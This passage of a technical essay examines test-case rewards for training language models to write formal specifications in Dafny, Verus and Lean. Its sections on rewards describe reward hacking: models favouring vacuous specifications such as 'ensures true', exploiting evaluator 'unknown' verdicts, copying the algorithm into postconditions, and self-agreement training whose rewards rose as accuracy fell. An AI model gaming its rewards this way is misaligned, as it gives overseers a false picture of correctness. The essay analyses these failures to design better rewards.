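# Test Cases as a Reinforcement Learning Reward for Formal Specifications

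## Specifications, tests and rewards

A formal specification states in mathematical logic what a program must do. Its precondition defines which inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition defines which outputs are correct for each of those inputs. Programmers write specifications so that a verifier, a tool that automatically checks code against its specification, can prove that the code is correct for every allowed input.

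Researchers now also train language models to write specifications, and test cases can provide the score that training needs for each attempt. A postcondition is usually declarative, meaning that it relates input to output without giving a way to compute or check the relation, so a computer often cannot run it directly. A trainer can pair it with an executable counterpart (code that returns true or false for a given input and output), compare the two on concrete cases, and reward the model for agreement. It is far from obvious that a model trained this way learns to write specifications that express what users wanted. Most of the difficulty appears even in very small programs.

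Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI agents can write both code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning an informal request into the right formal specification. Their test environment, *Verus-SpecGym*, is built on 581 competitive-programming problems.

### The Hoare triple, and a specification that is true but useless

The usual notation for relating a specification to a program comes from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare wrote $P\{Q\}R$ to mean that if assertion $P$ holds before program $Q$ starts, then assertion $R$ holds when $Q$ finishes. Most authors now write $\{P\}\,Q\,\{R\}$ and call it a Hoare triple. In Hoare's definition, $R$ need hold only "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. Some later definitions also require the program to finish.

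One that does so comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, a method for training models to write specifications for programs that already exist. Their running example is a small method called Max. It takes an array $a$ of natural numbers and returns a number $m$, which is the largest element, or −1 if the array is empty. Here is a plausible specification for it:

- Precondition: the array is not empty.
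- Postcondition: $\forall k.\; 0 \le k < |a| \Rightarrow m \ge a[k]$. In words, the result is at least every element.

The correct program satisfies this specification, and a verifier will confirm it. But for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the postcondition accepts 100 as well as 5, because 100 is also at least as large as every element. It lacks the requirement that the result be an element of the array. A full specification of this method needs that clause, the original clause, and a third requiring the result to be −1 when the array is empty, a case the precondition left out.

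The extreme case is the postcondition "true", written `ensures true` in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Every result satisfies it, so any implementation that finishes without a run-time error passes, and it gives no information about what the method does. A precondition of "false" has the same effect because it allows no inputs, so no implementation can violate the specification.

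Weak specifications cause problems in practice because a verifier usually checks a program one method at a time. When one method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's specification and ignores its code. The official Dafny guide gives the example of a method, Abs, that correctly computes absolute values but whose postcondition states only that the result is non-negative. Dafny cannot prove from this postcondition that Abs(3) equals 3, because a method that always returns 0 would also satisfy it.

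### What a verifier checks

Dafny translates code and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which tries to prove them. Verus does the same for Rust programs. It uses the solver Z3 to prove, before the program runs, that the code meets its specification in all possible executions, and it adds no run-time checks. In Lean, a general-purpose language and proof assistant, a person or a model instead supplies the proof, often with the help of automated tactics, and a core component called the kernel checks that it follows from the definitions and axioms.

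A failed check in Dafny is ambiguous, because either the code conflicts with the specification or the solver failed to find a proof that exists. A successful check shows only that the code matches the specification. Dafny's guide adds a caveat about the annotations a programmer writes, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

Better solvers would not remove that assumption, because a verifier only compares a program with a specification and has no access to the user's intention. Hoare already made the usefulness of program proofs conditional on whether the user's intentions can be put rigorously into assertions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise says that Lean can settle that a theorem's statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

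In a very public example from mathematics, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four criteria. Machines could do most of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A separate criterion was whether Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and for that the communities relied on careful vetting by experts in Lean and number theory.

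That kind of vetting is practical for one famous statement, but it is hard to see how it could work inside a training run. Huang and colleagues used 4,663 programs for training and validation and sampled eight candidate specifications per program at each step, over 20 passes through the data.

### Too weak, too strong, and a clash of vocabulary

Let $R$ be the set of input-output pairs that count as right, and let $S$ be the set of pairs a specification accepts. The specification is too weak if it accepts some wrong behaviour, and too strong if it rejects some right behaviour:

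$$\text{too weak: } S \not\subseteq R \qquad\qquad \text{too strong: } R \not\subseteq S$$

A specification is faithful when $S = R$. It can be both too weak and too strong, so fixing one fault does not rule out the other.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate both faults with a search problem. Given a sorted array and a number, a program must return the number's leftmost position, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. One postcondition is too weak because it requires only that the returned position hold the right number. For the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the number 20, it accepts position 3, though the leftmost 20 is at position 1. Another is too strong because it accepts only positions inside the array, so it rejects the correct answer of −1 for 24, which does not occur. A verifier may certify a wrong program if the postcondition is too weak, or fail to verify a correct one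 if it is too strong.

A precondition on its own is too weak if it accepts an invalid input and too strong if it rejects a valid one. Strengthening a precondition makes a program easier to verify (the precondition "false" makes it trivial), whereas strengthening a postcondition makes it harder. A precondition that accepts extra inputs requires the program to handle unintended cases. Authors also differ on what a whole specification accepts when an input fails the precondition. Huang and colleagues treat a specification as the implication "if the precondition holds, then the postcondition holds", which is true for every output when the precondition fails. The non-empty condition on Max then makes the specification too weak, because it accepts any answer for an empty array. Agarwal and colleagues count an input-output pair as accepted only if the input satisfies the precondition, so the same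 condition makes the specification too strong.

Researchers mostly use the words "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but in conflicting ways. Huang and colleagues call a specification complete when it allows only what the program can do. Agarwal and colleagues call nearly the same property soundness. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) do the same for postconditions in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, but swap the two words for preconditions.

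| Property | Huang and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition accepts no wrong output | complete | sound | sound |
| Postcondition accepts every right output | sound | complete | complete |
| Precondition accepts no invalid input | no separate term | sound | complete |
| Precondition accepts every valid input | no separate term | complete | sound |

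The terms are swapped because Ye and colleagues judge a specification by the set of programs that satisfy it, and call it sound if that set contains only correct programs. A precondition that allows more inputs is harder to satisfy, so fewer programs qualify. One of their tasks is to remove the element at index $k$ from an array, where $k$ must be smaller than the array's length. If a model requires $k$ to be smaller than the length minus one, it excludes the last element, and they call the precondition unsound. Agarwal and colleagues would call it incomplete. Percentages for "soundness" from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

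### Accurate about what?

The three groups define the set $R$ of right behaviours differently. Huang and colleagues take it to be whatever the existing program does, while Agarwal and colleagues take it to be what the person who wrote the problem wanted. Ye and colleagues compare against a reference specification that people wrote or reviewed by hand, as a formal stand-in for what the person wanted.

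The difference hardly matters for a correct program with one right answer per input, but it matters a great deal when the program has a bug. Suppose Max skipped the last element of the array by mistake. A specification that described this program perfectly would require the largest element among all but the last, and it would pass the verifier even though it included the bug. Huang and colleagues explicitly define accuracy relative to the program, and they do not try to infer an intention that the code does not contain.

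Correct programs can cause this problem too. If a user asks for any position at which a number occurs, several answers may be right, but a deterministic program always returns the same one. A specification that allows only the program's answer will then reject others the user would have accepted. A high score against program behaviour is therefore evidence that a specification matches the user's intent only to the extent that the program is correct and the user wanted its particular choice among the acceptable answers.

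### From a check to a reward

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate reference answers, and the quality of those answers limits what it can learn. In reinforcement learning, the model instead samples several attempts, a reward function scores them, and a parameter update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from any program that returns a verdict, such as a compiler or a test suite. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest kind of reward, which is 1 if an automatic check finds the attempt equivalent to a known answer and 0 otherwise.

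A common training algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Attempts that score above their group's average get a positive advantage and become more likely, while those below it become less likely. Every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. The full training objective also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

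An attempt's advantage therefore depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group gives the model no direction for improvement. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare outcomes, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out for questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. A single success among eight gets +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half of them succeed, and it gets this larger advantage even if the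 checker rewarded it by mistake.

If the reward is 1 whenever a specification passes the verifier, an empty specification can score as well as an accurate one. For example, if one of eight attempts at specifying Max is accurate, one is `ensures true`, and six fail, the accurate and empty specifications both get +1.73, so the update doesn't favour the accurate one. The empty one is also much easier to prove, so a model that is exploring will probably find it more often. Huang and colleagues point out that an empty specification that verifies can outscore a serious attempt that does not.

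Rewarding faithfulness directly is difficult because no general procedure can decide whether a specification is faithful. The user's intention exists only as an informal description or in the user's head, and an algorithm cannot compare a formula with either. An expert could write a trusted reference specification for every task, but this would be expensive. Checking that a candidate is equivalent to the reference would still require proving implications between logical formulas, and no algorithm can decide every such implication when the formulas can be arbitrary statements about the integers. Ye and colleagues have reference specifications, so they first try to prove the implications, then use tests if the prover is inconclusive.

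The remaining option is to check a specification against concrete cases with known verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues describe their own use of such cases as an approximation, in which passing is evidence of faithfulness if the tests cover the relevant boundary cases. The score is a proxy reward, so a specification can score well without capturing what the designers want. For example, a specification of an array's maximum might require only that the result be at least as large as every element. It would get full marks if no test paired an array with a number larger than its maximum.

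## How a declarative postcondition is made to run

Scoring a specification on a test case requires checking whether it holds for one input and one output. This is sometimes easy. The weak postcondition for Max contains the quantifier "for every $k$", but $k$ ranges only over positions in the array, so for an array of five elements, a computer can compare the result with each element and return true or false.

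The greatest common divisor is harder, at least in its textbook form. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, takes up a definition from Hayes and Jones's *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989). The number $D$ is the greatest common divisor of $I$ and $J$ if

$$D \mid I \;\wedge\; D \mid J \;\wedge\; \neg\exists E \in \mathbb{N}.\; (E \mid I \,\wedge\, E \mid J \,\wedge\, E > D)$$

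where $D \mid I$ means that $D$ divides $I$. The last condition rules out any larger common divisor, and it ranges over infinitely many numbers. A program that tried each $E$ in turn would reject a wrong answer once it reached a larger common divisor, but it would never finish checking a right one.

Besides infinite ranges, ghost functions can prevent a specification from being run. A ghost function exists only for the verifier to use in proofs, and the compiler leaves it out of the finished program. Even if the function is easy to compute, there is no compiled code to run. Other statements have no decision procedure, meaning no algorithm that always returns the right yes or no. For example, a postcondition might require a program analyser to return true exactly when its input program eventually stops. Checking the analyser's answer for every program would require solving the halting problem,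 which no algorithm can do.

The greatest common divisor has a decision procedure, but it doesn't follow from a literal reading of the formula. Several methods can produce a verdict from a formula like this, and they differ in how many specifications they can handle and how trustworthy their results are.

### Translating the specification mechanically

Huang and colleagues build a true-or-false function, SpecCheck, from the text of each Dafny specification. Its parameters are the method's inputs and outputs. If the preconditions are $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and the postconditions are $E_1, E_2, \dots$, then

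$$\text{SpecCheck}(x, y) \;=\; (R_1 \wedge R_2 \wedge \dots) \Rightarrow (E_1 \wedge E_2 \wedge \dots)$$

The program is compiled together with SpecCheck and dropped from the dataset if compilation fails. If it compiles, checking a case is an ordinary function call. With the weak specification of Max and the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], SpecCheck returns true for the wrong results 14 and 100 and false for 3. The call always finishes, because SpecCheck is not recursive and Dafny by default proves that every function terminates.

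Verus has a comparable translator called `exec_spec`, a macro that rewrites code before compilation. The programmer puts a specification inside it, and the macro generates ordinary Rust code in which mathematical sequences become vectors and quantifiers become loops. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, the specification requires every point in a list to lie on the line $y = x$. The generated function goes through the list and returns false as soon as it finds a point off the line, or true if it finds none.

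The original `exec_spec` supported little beyond Rust's basic types, indexing and length for sequences, and quantifiers over a single variable with a concrete range. Agarwal and colleagues found this insufficient for many competitive-programming problems, so they added sets, multisets (sets that count repeats), maps, more sequence operations, and quantifiers over several variables. Each quantified variable must still be a machine integer or a character with a lower and an upper limit, though a limit may depend on earlier variables. A specification can therefore quantify over all pairs of positions $i < j$ in an array, but not over all natural numbers.

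They also added a version of the macro, `exec_spec_unverified`, that generates the same Rust code without a proof that it is equivalent to the specification. The original macro, now called `exec_spec_verified`, generates this proof, which also rules out arithmetic overflow and infinite loops. However, Verus sometimes fails to complete the proof even when the code is fine, and the resulting errors are hard to debug. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the unverified version is enough because they use the code only to run tests, never inside a verified program. An overflow then appears as a run-time error on the test that triggers it. This seems reasonable for a benchmark, though it means trusting the translator to preserve the specification's meaning.

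Mechanical translation loses the programs whose specifications it cannot handle. Huang and colleagues lost 17.0% of the programs that had reached this stage in Py2Dfy, a collection of Python programs translated into Dafny. They lost 7.1% in the older benchmark DafnyBench and none in DafnyComp, which comes from programming contests. They attribute the losses to leaving out constructs that cannot run, such as ghost functions and unbounded quantifiers.

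In the Py2Dfy dataset, however, non-runnable logic was a minor cause of loss. Of the 1,146 programs lost, 897 failed because of unresolved names or dependencies. Ghost constructs accounted for 23 and quantifiers that would not compile for 20, together 0.6% of the 6,761 programs tried. An earlier filter had already removed 9,145 programs, mostly because their structure did not fit the test harness. The 0.6% may not carry over to specifications that experts write by hand, because programs that began as Python may have unusually runnable specifications.

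### Asking Lean for a decision

In Lean, a logical statement is a different kind of object from a true-or-false value. To convert a statement to such a value, Lean looks for a `Decidable` instance, a procedure that returns either a proof of the statement or a proof of its negation. Lean has these procedures for integer comparisons, "and", "or", "not", and "every $i$ below $n$", and it automatically combines them to match the structure of a larger statement.

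The postcondition for Ye and colleagues' task of removing the element at index $k$ requires the result to be one element shorter, with the elements before $k$ unchanged and each later element moved one place to the left. Every quantifier is bounded, so Lean can decide the whole statement for a concrete array. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] with $k = 2$, Lean rejects the output [1, 2, 4, 4] because the last element should be 5. The verdict comes with a proof about the original statement, so it doesn't rely on a separate translation that might have changed the meaning.

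When Lean cannot decide a case automatically, Ye and colleagues use `plausible`, a Lean tactic for random testing. It generates values for the remaining quantified variables and checks the statement on them. One failing value refutes a "for every" claim, but finding none doesn't prove it. Suppose a program returns 6 as the greatest common divisor of 24 and 36. Only 12 refutes this answer, and a random search could easily miss it.

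Ye and colleagues' evaluator therefore has more than two possible outcomes. If a prover finds a general proof of a relation between a candidate specification and the reference, the evaluator reports that the relation holds. If testing finds a counterexample, it reports that the relation fails, and if the relation only passes the tests, it reports that the relation might hold. For a small number of complicated relations, testing gives no answer and the evaluator returns "unknown". To reduce these cases, it also checks the negation and uses whichever answer is definite.

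Ye and colleagues report benchmark scores as a range, counting every "unknown" once as a failure and once as a success, but training needs a single number. Counting "unknown" as a failure seems safer. It would penalise some correct specifications, but counting it as a success would reward the model for writing statements that the tools cannot evaluate, and the model could exploit that.

### Writing a separate checker

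A person or a model can also write the executable counterpart separately. Fuchs does this for the greatest common divisor. A divisor of a positive number cannot be larger than the number, so the search for a larger common divisor can stop at $I$. If the proposed answer for 24 and 36 is 6, a checker built this way tries values up to 24, finds 12, and rejects 6.

According to Fuchs, Hayes and Jones doubted that such a convenient limit would always be available. Fuchs concedes that one can be hard to find and falls back on an "educated guess". A guess may be tolerable when a person is exploring how a specification behaves, but it is risky in a checker that assigns rewards. With a limit of 10, the checker would never try 12 and would accept 6 as the greatest common divisor of 24 and 36.

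Fuchs's careful version also contains a small mistake. It relies on the largest divisor of an integer being the integer itself, which is false for zero, since every positive integer divides zero. If zero counts as a natural number, as it does in Dafny and Lean, the greatest common divisor of 0 and 5 is 5. Fuchs's version tries only answers up to the first number, here 0, so it rejects 5, which the original definition accepts.

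A proof that the checker and the declarative postcondition agree on all inputs would catch this mistake, whereas tests would catch it only if one of them had zero as the first number. The proofs from `exec_spec_verified` provide this kind of assurance for generated code, but somebody has to construct the proof for a separately written checker, possibly a new one for every candidate specification. In a training run that samples thousands of specifications, the model would probably have to write the checkers too. Without an independent source of test labels, the specification and its checker could then agree because both contain the same misreading of the task.

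### Proving one case at a time

The last route needs no executable code. The trainer fixes the input and output and asks the verifier to prove a statement about the specification. For Max, Huang and colleagues write a short Dafny method that assumes the array is [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], sets the result to 3, and states that the specification is false for this pair. Dafny proves it, so the specification rejects 3. The corresponding proofs fail for 14, for 100, and for an empty array with the result 99. These verdicts match those from running SpecCheck.

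This approach can handle ghost functions and quantifiers that will not compile. However, a failed check in Dafny is ambiguous, so failing to prove that the specification rejects a case does not establish that it accepts the case. Huang and colleagues also warn against using the number of error messages as a score, since a single failed case can produce several.

Agarwal and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by asking Verus to prove both possible answers, and they use execution as a fallback:

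1. The evaluator inserts the concrete case into two files, one asserting that the specification accepts it and the other that the specification rejects it.
2. Verus tries to prove both assertions. If either proof succeeds, the evaluator has its verdict.
3. If neither succeeds, the evaluator compiles the specification with `exec_spec_unverified` and runs it on the case.
4. If the code does not compile, the evaluator records a compile or syntax error. If the run crashes or exceeds its time limit, the result is indeterminate.

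The model can also supply lemmas, proved facts that may help Verus with step 2. For the two highest-scoring models, execution settled a large fraction of the postcondition tests and proof settled a smaller one. Proof did better on preconditions that should accept a valid input. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that relations between inputs and outputs are often too complex for the solver, even though a computer can easily evaluate them on a particular case.

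Proof is also slower than execution. Huang and colleagues timed both on ten randomly selected programs, and case-by-case proof took 8.01 times as long on average, about 7.7 seconds per program compared with just under one second. This is partly why they chose execution for training. Checking and scoring candidates already took 47.8% of each training step, and slower checks would leave expensive graphics processors idle.

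The eightfold average slowdown combines two very different results. The slowdown was 14.26-fold on five programs from DafnyComp but only 1.96-fold on five from Py2Dfy, and Huang and colleagues trained only on Py2Dfy. Running the tests took about 28% of the time spent on Dafny checks during training, so if the 1.96-fold figure held throughout, switching to proofs would have increased total checking time by roughly a quarter. Five programs are too few to establish this. Huang and colleagues also found that proof can be unstable under fixed time limits, so predictable run times may be a stronger reason to prefer execution than average speed.

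Trying proof first makes more sense for a benchmark that evaluates each submission once than for training. Agarwal and colleagues have an average of 234 tests per problem, and each test can require two proof attempts. A trainer that used the same procedure for eight candidate specifications could need more than 3,700 verifier runs for a single problem before any execution.

### The dispute over executable specifications

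Long before anyone trained language models to write specifications, software engineers argued about whether specifications should be executable. Hayes and Jones warned against limiting specification languages to executable constructs. They conceded that it is difficult to relate a specification to what users require, but thought that people should look for solutions other than executing it.

Fuchs groups their objections under four claims:

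- Executability limits what a specification can express and encourages authors to include algorithmic detail.
- Proving general properties is much more powerful than running individual tests.
- An executable specification may produce one particular answer where several are acceptable, and may tempt programmers to copy its algorithm.
- It is easier to verify a program against an abstract specification than against an executable one with different data structures.

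Fuchs considered incorrect software a more serious problem than limited expressiveness. Users need to find out early whether a specification describes what they want, and they can do so by running it. Fuchs rewrote most of Hayes and Jones's examples in a logic programming language, where a program states relations and the computer searches for values that satisfy them. The specification of sorting, for instance, still defined the output only as an ordered permutation of the input. To run it, the computer generated permutations until it found an ordered one.

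Fuchs granted that the searches could be very inefficient, that a finite number of tests could not predict general behaviour, and that executability contributed little to verifying an implementation. But Fuchs showed that many specifications can run without a new algorithm for solving the problem.

Much of this disagreement was about running a specification to find an output. A test-based reward only has to check a given output, which is usually far easier. Sorting ten distinct numbers by generating permutations could take up to 3,628,800 attempts, but checking a proposed answer takes nine comparisons for the order and a count of the elements. The worry about particular answers also mostly doesn't apply, because a checker can accept two records with the same key in either order.

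The objection about expressiveness survives. One of Hayes and Jones's examples specifies $r_1$ as an approximate square root of $x$ by requiring that some real number $r$ satisfy

$$r^2 = x \;\wedge\; |r_1 - r| < 0.01$$

Fuchs remarks that this specification cannot even be used to test a proposed answer, and argues that specifications should show how to construct what they describe. As written, the formula requires a search through the real numbers. But for $r_1 \ge 0.01$, some algebra shows that it is equivalent to $(r_1 - 0.01)^2 < x < (r_1 + 0.01)^2$, which a computer can check exactly using fractions.

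If only runnable specifications can earn a test-based reward, a model earns nothing for writing the original formula, however faithful that formula is. Training would then favour the rewritten version and, more generally, whatever style the translator accepts. Some of this pressure is harmless. Agarwal and colleagues report that for at least 86% of their problems, at least one model wrote a specification that was compatible with `exec_spec` and passed every test. The runnable part of the language therefore seems adequate for most contest problems, although these have finite inputs and outputs and may suit it unusually well. A low score can still reflect trouble with the translator, since compile and syntax errors were the most common outcome among the weaker models in several categories of test.

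More harmfully, a model could learn to restate the algorithm as a postcondition. Such a specification runs well and matches the program on every test, but it repeats any bug in the program and does little to help a reader spot it. Ye and colleagues looked for this copying when they gave models the correct code and asked for a specification, and they found no evidence of it. However, their prompts told the models not to restate the implementation, and the models were not being trained on a reward that copying could satisfy.

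## How agreement on test inputs becomes a reward

Once a computer can decide whether a specification accepts a particular input and output, a trainer needs something to compare that verdict with. The trainer can use a test that already includes the right answer, or a checker that a model wrote separately. Either comparison could be called a reward for agreement, but the two require very different things from outside the model.

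### Labelled tests and mutual agreement

In the labelled-test arrangement, the trainer has $n$ cases. Each has an input $x_i$, an output $y_i$ and a label $\ell_i$, which is 1 if a right specification must accept the pair and 0 if it must reject it. The model writes a specification $S$, a tool translates it into an executable counterpart $C_S$, and the reward is the share of cases on which the counterpart returns the label:

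$$r_{\text{labelled}}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_S(x_i, y_i) = \ell_i\,\big]$$

The bold 1 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The counterpart only runs the specification, so the labels provide all the information about what counts as right. The trainer therefore needs trustworthy labels and a translator that preserves the specification's meaning.

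In the mutual-agreement arrangement, a model writes the specification $S$ and, separately, a checker $K$. The reward is the share of cases on which they agree:

$$r_{\text{mutual}}(S, K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,V_S(x_i, y_i) = K(x_i, y_i)\,\big]$$

Here $V_S$ is the specification's verdict, which must come from a source other than $K$, such as proving one case at a time. The formula contains no labels, so a trainer could in principle use any informal problem description, even one without a test suite.

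The trainer still has to choose the test cases carefully. If the outputs are random, almost every input-output pair is wrong, so a checker that always returns false will agree almost perfectly with a faithful specification. The formula also gives a full score to any two equivalent statements, even if both misread the task in the same way, so the trainer needs some outside reason to think that agreement reflects the task.

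As of December 2026, no published training run appears to have rewarded a specification and a separately written checker for agreeing with each other. The closest work on specifications is *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). There, a specification agent is asked for a statement that should hold of a program, or for one that should fail, and a prover then tries to prove the statement or its negation. The reward depends on whether the outcome matches the request, and an unresolved attempt gives no signal. This rewards agreement with a proof, and alone it would reward a trivially true statement whenever the request was for one that holds.

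Researchers have tried something closer to mutual agreement with code and unit tests. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), one model writes both, and the pairs in which the code passes all the tests become training examples. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both the coder and tester roles during training, but it still relies on outside labels because every task comes with ground-truth tests. These tests determine which programs count as correct, and the reward for a generated test depends on how well it separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

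*CoSPlay* (2026) compares the code and tests a model writes while answering a problem, and derives conditions under which the comparison is informative. Generated code can help judge tests if it meets a fairly loose quality threshold, but generated tests must meet a stricter one to help judge code. To meet that stricter threshold, the method keeps a test input only if several sampled answers mostly agree on the output. This tends to discard inputs designed to catch plausible mistakes, because their correct outputs are harder to work out. A specification and its checker would probably face the same trade-off.

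Training on self-generated agreement can also fail badly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a run that rewarded answers for matching the majority of the model's own samples. In roughly 260 steps, the share of these rewards that were correct dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48, even though the model was earning more and more reward. In another case, the accuracy of sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Agreement between a specification and a checker might be more robust than a majority vote, because specifications and checkers have different forms, but nobody seems to have tested this.

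The outside signal can come from something other than a test. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained a model to turn mathematical problems into Lean statements using a syntax check and another language model's judgement of whether the statement matched the problem. Training on 859 unlabelled problems raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on the ProofNet benchmark from 4.04% to 26.15%. This method relies on the judge's accuracy instead of on correct test labels. Labelled tests are often available for programs, and the rest of this section covers those tests.

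### Four kinds of test

Agarwal and colleagues sort tests into four groups, each exposing one defect. The examples below use their task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array.

| Test | A right specification | Defect exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accepts the input | precondition too strong | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] exposes a precondition that forbids repeats |
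| Invalid input | rejects the input | precondition too weak | [3, 2, 3] exposes a precondition that checks only the length |
| Right output | accepts the pair | postcondition too strong | −1 for an absent number exposes a postcondition that allows only positions in the array |
| Wrong output | rejects the pair | postcondition too weak | the position of a later 20 exposes a postcondition that allows any occurrence |

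Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, merge the valid-input and right-output checks into one positive test. For a precondition $\text{pre}$ and a postcondition $\text{post}$, their conditions for passing are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{positive test } (x, y):&\quad \text{pre}(x) \wedge \text{post}(x, y)\\
\text{invalid input } x:&\quad \neg\,\text{pre}(x)\\
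\text{wrong output } (x, \tilde y):&\quad \text{pre}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{post}(x, \tilde y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The wrong-output condition includes $\text{pre}(x)$, so a specification gets no credit for rejecting an output if its precondition excludes the input. A wrong-output test can therefore also reveal a precondition that is too strong. SpecCheck, the function that Huang and colleagues build from each specification, rejects a pair under the same condition.

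Huang and colleagues use only wrong outputs in their reward. The verifier covers right outputs by proving that the postcondition accepts whatever the program returns on every input the precondition allows. It also catches some preconditions that are too weak. For example, Dafny will not verify a program that might read outside an array, so a precondition fails if it allows an input that would cause such a read. In the labelled-test formula, every label is 0 and a proof replaces the cases labelled 1.

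A trainer without a program to verify against needs the other kinds of test and has to decide how to combine them. Pooling them into a single agreement rate gives too much credit to permissive specifications. Agarwal and colleagues have on average 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs per problem, so a specification that accepted everything would agree with 158 of the 234 labels, or about 68%. They avoid this by counting a specification as correct only if it passes every test. That rule is good for a benchmark, but it gives GRPO little to learn from on hard problems, where every attempt in a group may fail at least one test. A compromise would be to reward the lower of two rates, acceptance on positive cases and rejection on negative ones. A specification that always accepts or always rejects would then get zero, and partial improvements would still count.

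### Where the tests come from

The cheapest way to get correct outputs is to run a program that already works. Huang and colleagues ask a language model for five inputs per method and run the program on them to get the outputs. If a run fails, they return the error to the model, which can revise its input for up to three rounds. The model then generates three wrong outputs for each input. After removing duplicates and tests that did not run, they had an average of 11.64 tests per program in their training and validation data. Across all three of their datasets, they generated 58,256 tests for about $250 in model fees, or less than half a cent each.

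Useful wrong outputs are harder to make than arbitrary ones, and the choice of outputs affects a specification's score. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing specifications of Java methods, changes outputs by fixed rules. For an integer, these include adding or subtracting 1 or 2 and replacing it with 0. With the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], whose maximum is 5, these rules give 6, 4, 7, 3 and 0. The weak postcondition for Max rejects three of these five, a score of 60%. Huang and colleagues choose 14, 100 and 3 for the same array, and the postcondition rejects only one of the three, which lowers its score to 33%.

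The choice of 14 and 100 is deliberate. Huang and colleagues build tests from wrong outputs that an existing specification might still accept, because an output that every specification rejects cannot separate good attempts from bad. If the specification in the original dataset rejects most of the tests, either it is accurate or the tests have missed its weaknesses. They therefore ask a language model which wrong behaviours the specification might still accept, and use its answer to generate more tests.

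A trainer can also change the program and record what it does. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, ask a model for plausible one-line bugs and keep the faulty programs that pass at least one test and fail at least one. For supervised fine-tuning, they select assertions that hold on correct runs and reject enough of the faulty ones. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) applies a similar check to postconditions and calls it "an operational proxy for behavioral coverage". Errors produced this way look like those programmers make, but they can miss whole classes of wrong output. Most small bugs in a maximum-finding program still return some element of the array, so they would not expose a specification that omits this requirement.

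Running a program is another, less reliable way to label inputs. Misu and colleagues automatically generate candidate inputs and run the reference program on each. They label an input valid if the program returns normally, and treat it as a candidate invalid input if the program throws an exception or times out. This works for null references and positions outside an array. But a search program that expects a sorted array may return normally on the unsorted array [3, 2, 3], and the procedure would then label that input valid. Whether an input is allowed can depend on an agreement between the program and its callers that running the program does not reveal.

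Agarwal and colleagues get such labels from Codeforces, the programming-contest site that supplied their problems. Its official tests provide valid inputs and right outputs. Contestants can also "hack" a rival's program that has passed those tests by submitting an input meant to break it. An input that the site rejects as invalid becomes an invalid-input test. Any other input becomes a valid-input test, and the rival program's output becomes a right-output or wrong-output test, depending on how the site judges it.

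These labels are probably the best available for matching human intent, but they depend on problem setters having written code to judge inputs and outputs before training. That code is in effect an executable specification of each task, which ordinary software rarely has. The tests transfer part of that specification to the model.

When there are no human-written tests, a model can write them from the description. Ye, Yang and colleagues first have a model split the description into requirements, such as a rule for breaking ties when two elements are equally frequent, and then write tests for each one. A reference program supplies the right outputs, and the model alters them so that they violate the requirement. Once a specification passes all these tests, the model writes more tests meant to make it fail. The researchers used this procedure to produce data for supervised fine-tuning. If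 no reference program is available, a model writes that too, and any misunderstanding in that program carries over into the labels.

The method in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) has the model write test cases alongside the specification. It then searches for a different output that the specification also accepts, first at random and then by making small changes to the intended output. Any such output counts as a defect, which is correct only if the task has a single right answer. For a task that allows any position where a number occurs, the search would penalise a specification for accepting a valid alternative.

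### Scoring four specifications of Max

Huang and colleagues add up rewards from four stages. An answer earns 0.05 if it contains Dafny code that the program can extract, 0.15 if the code compiles, and 0.30 if Dafny verifies it. The last stage runs the wrong-output tests:

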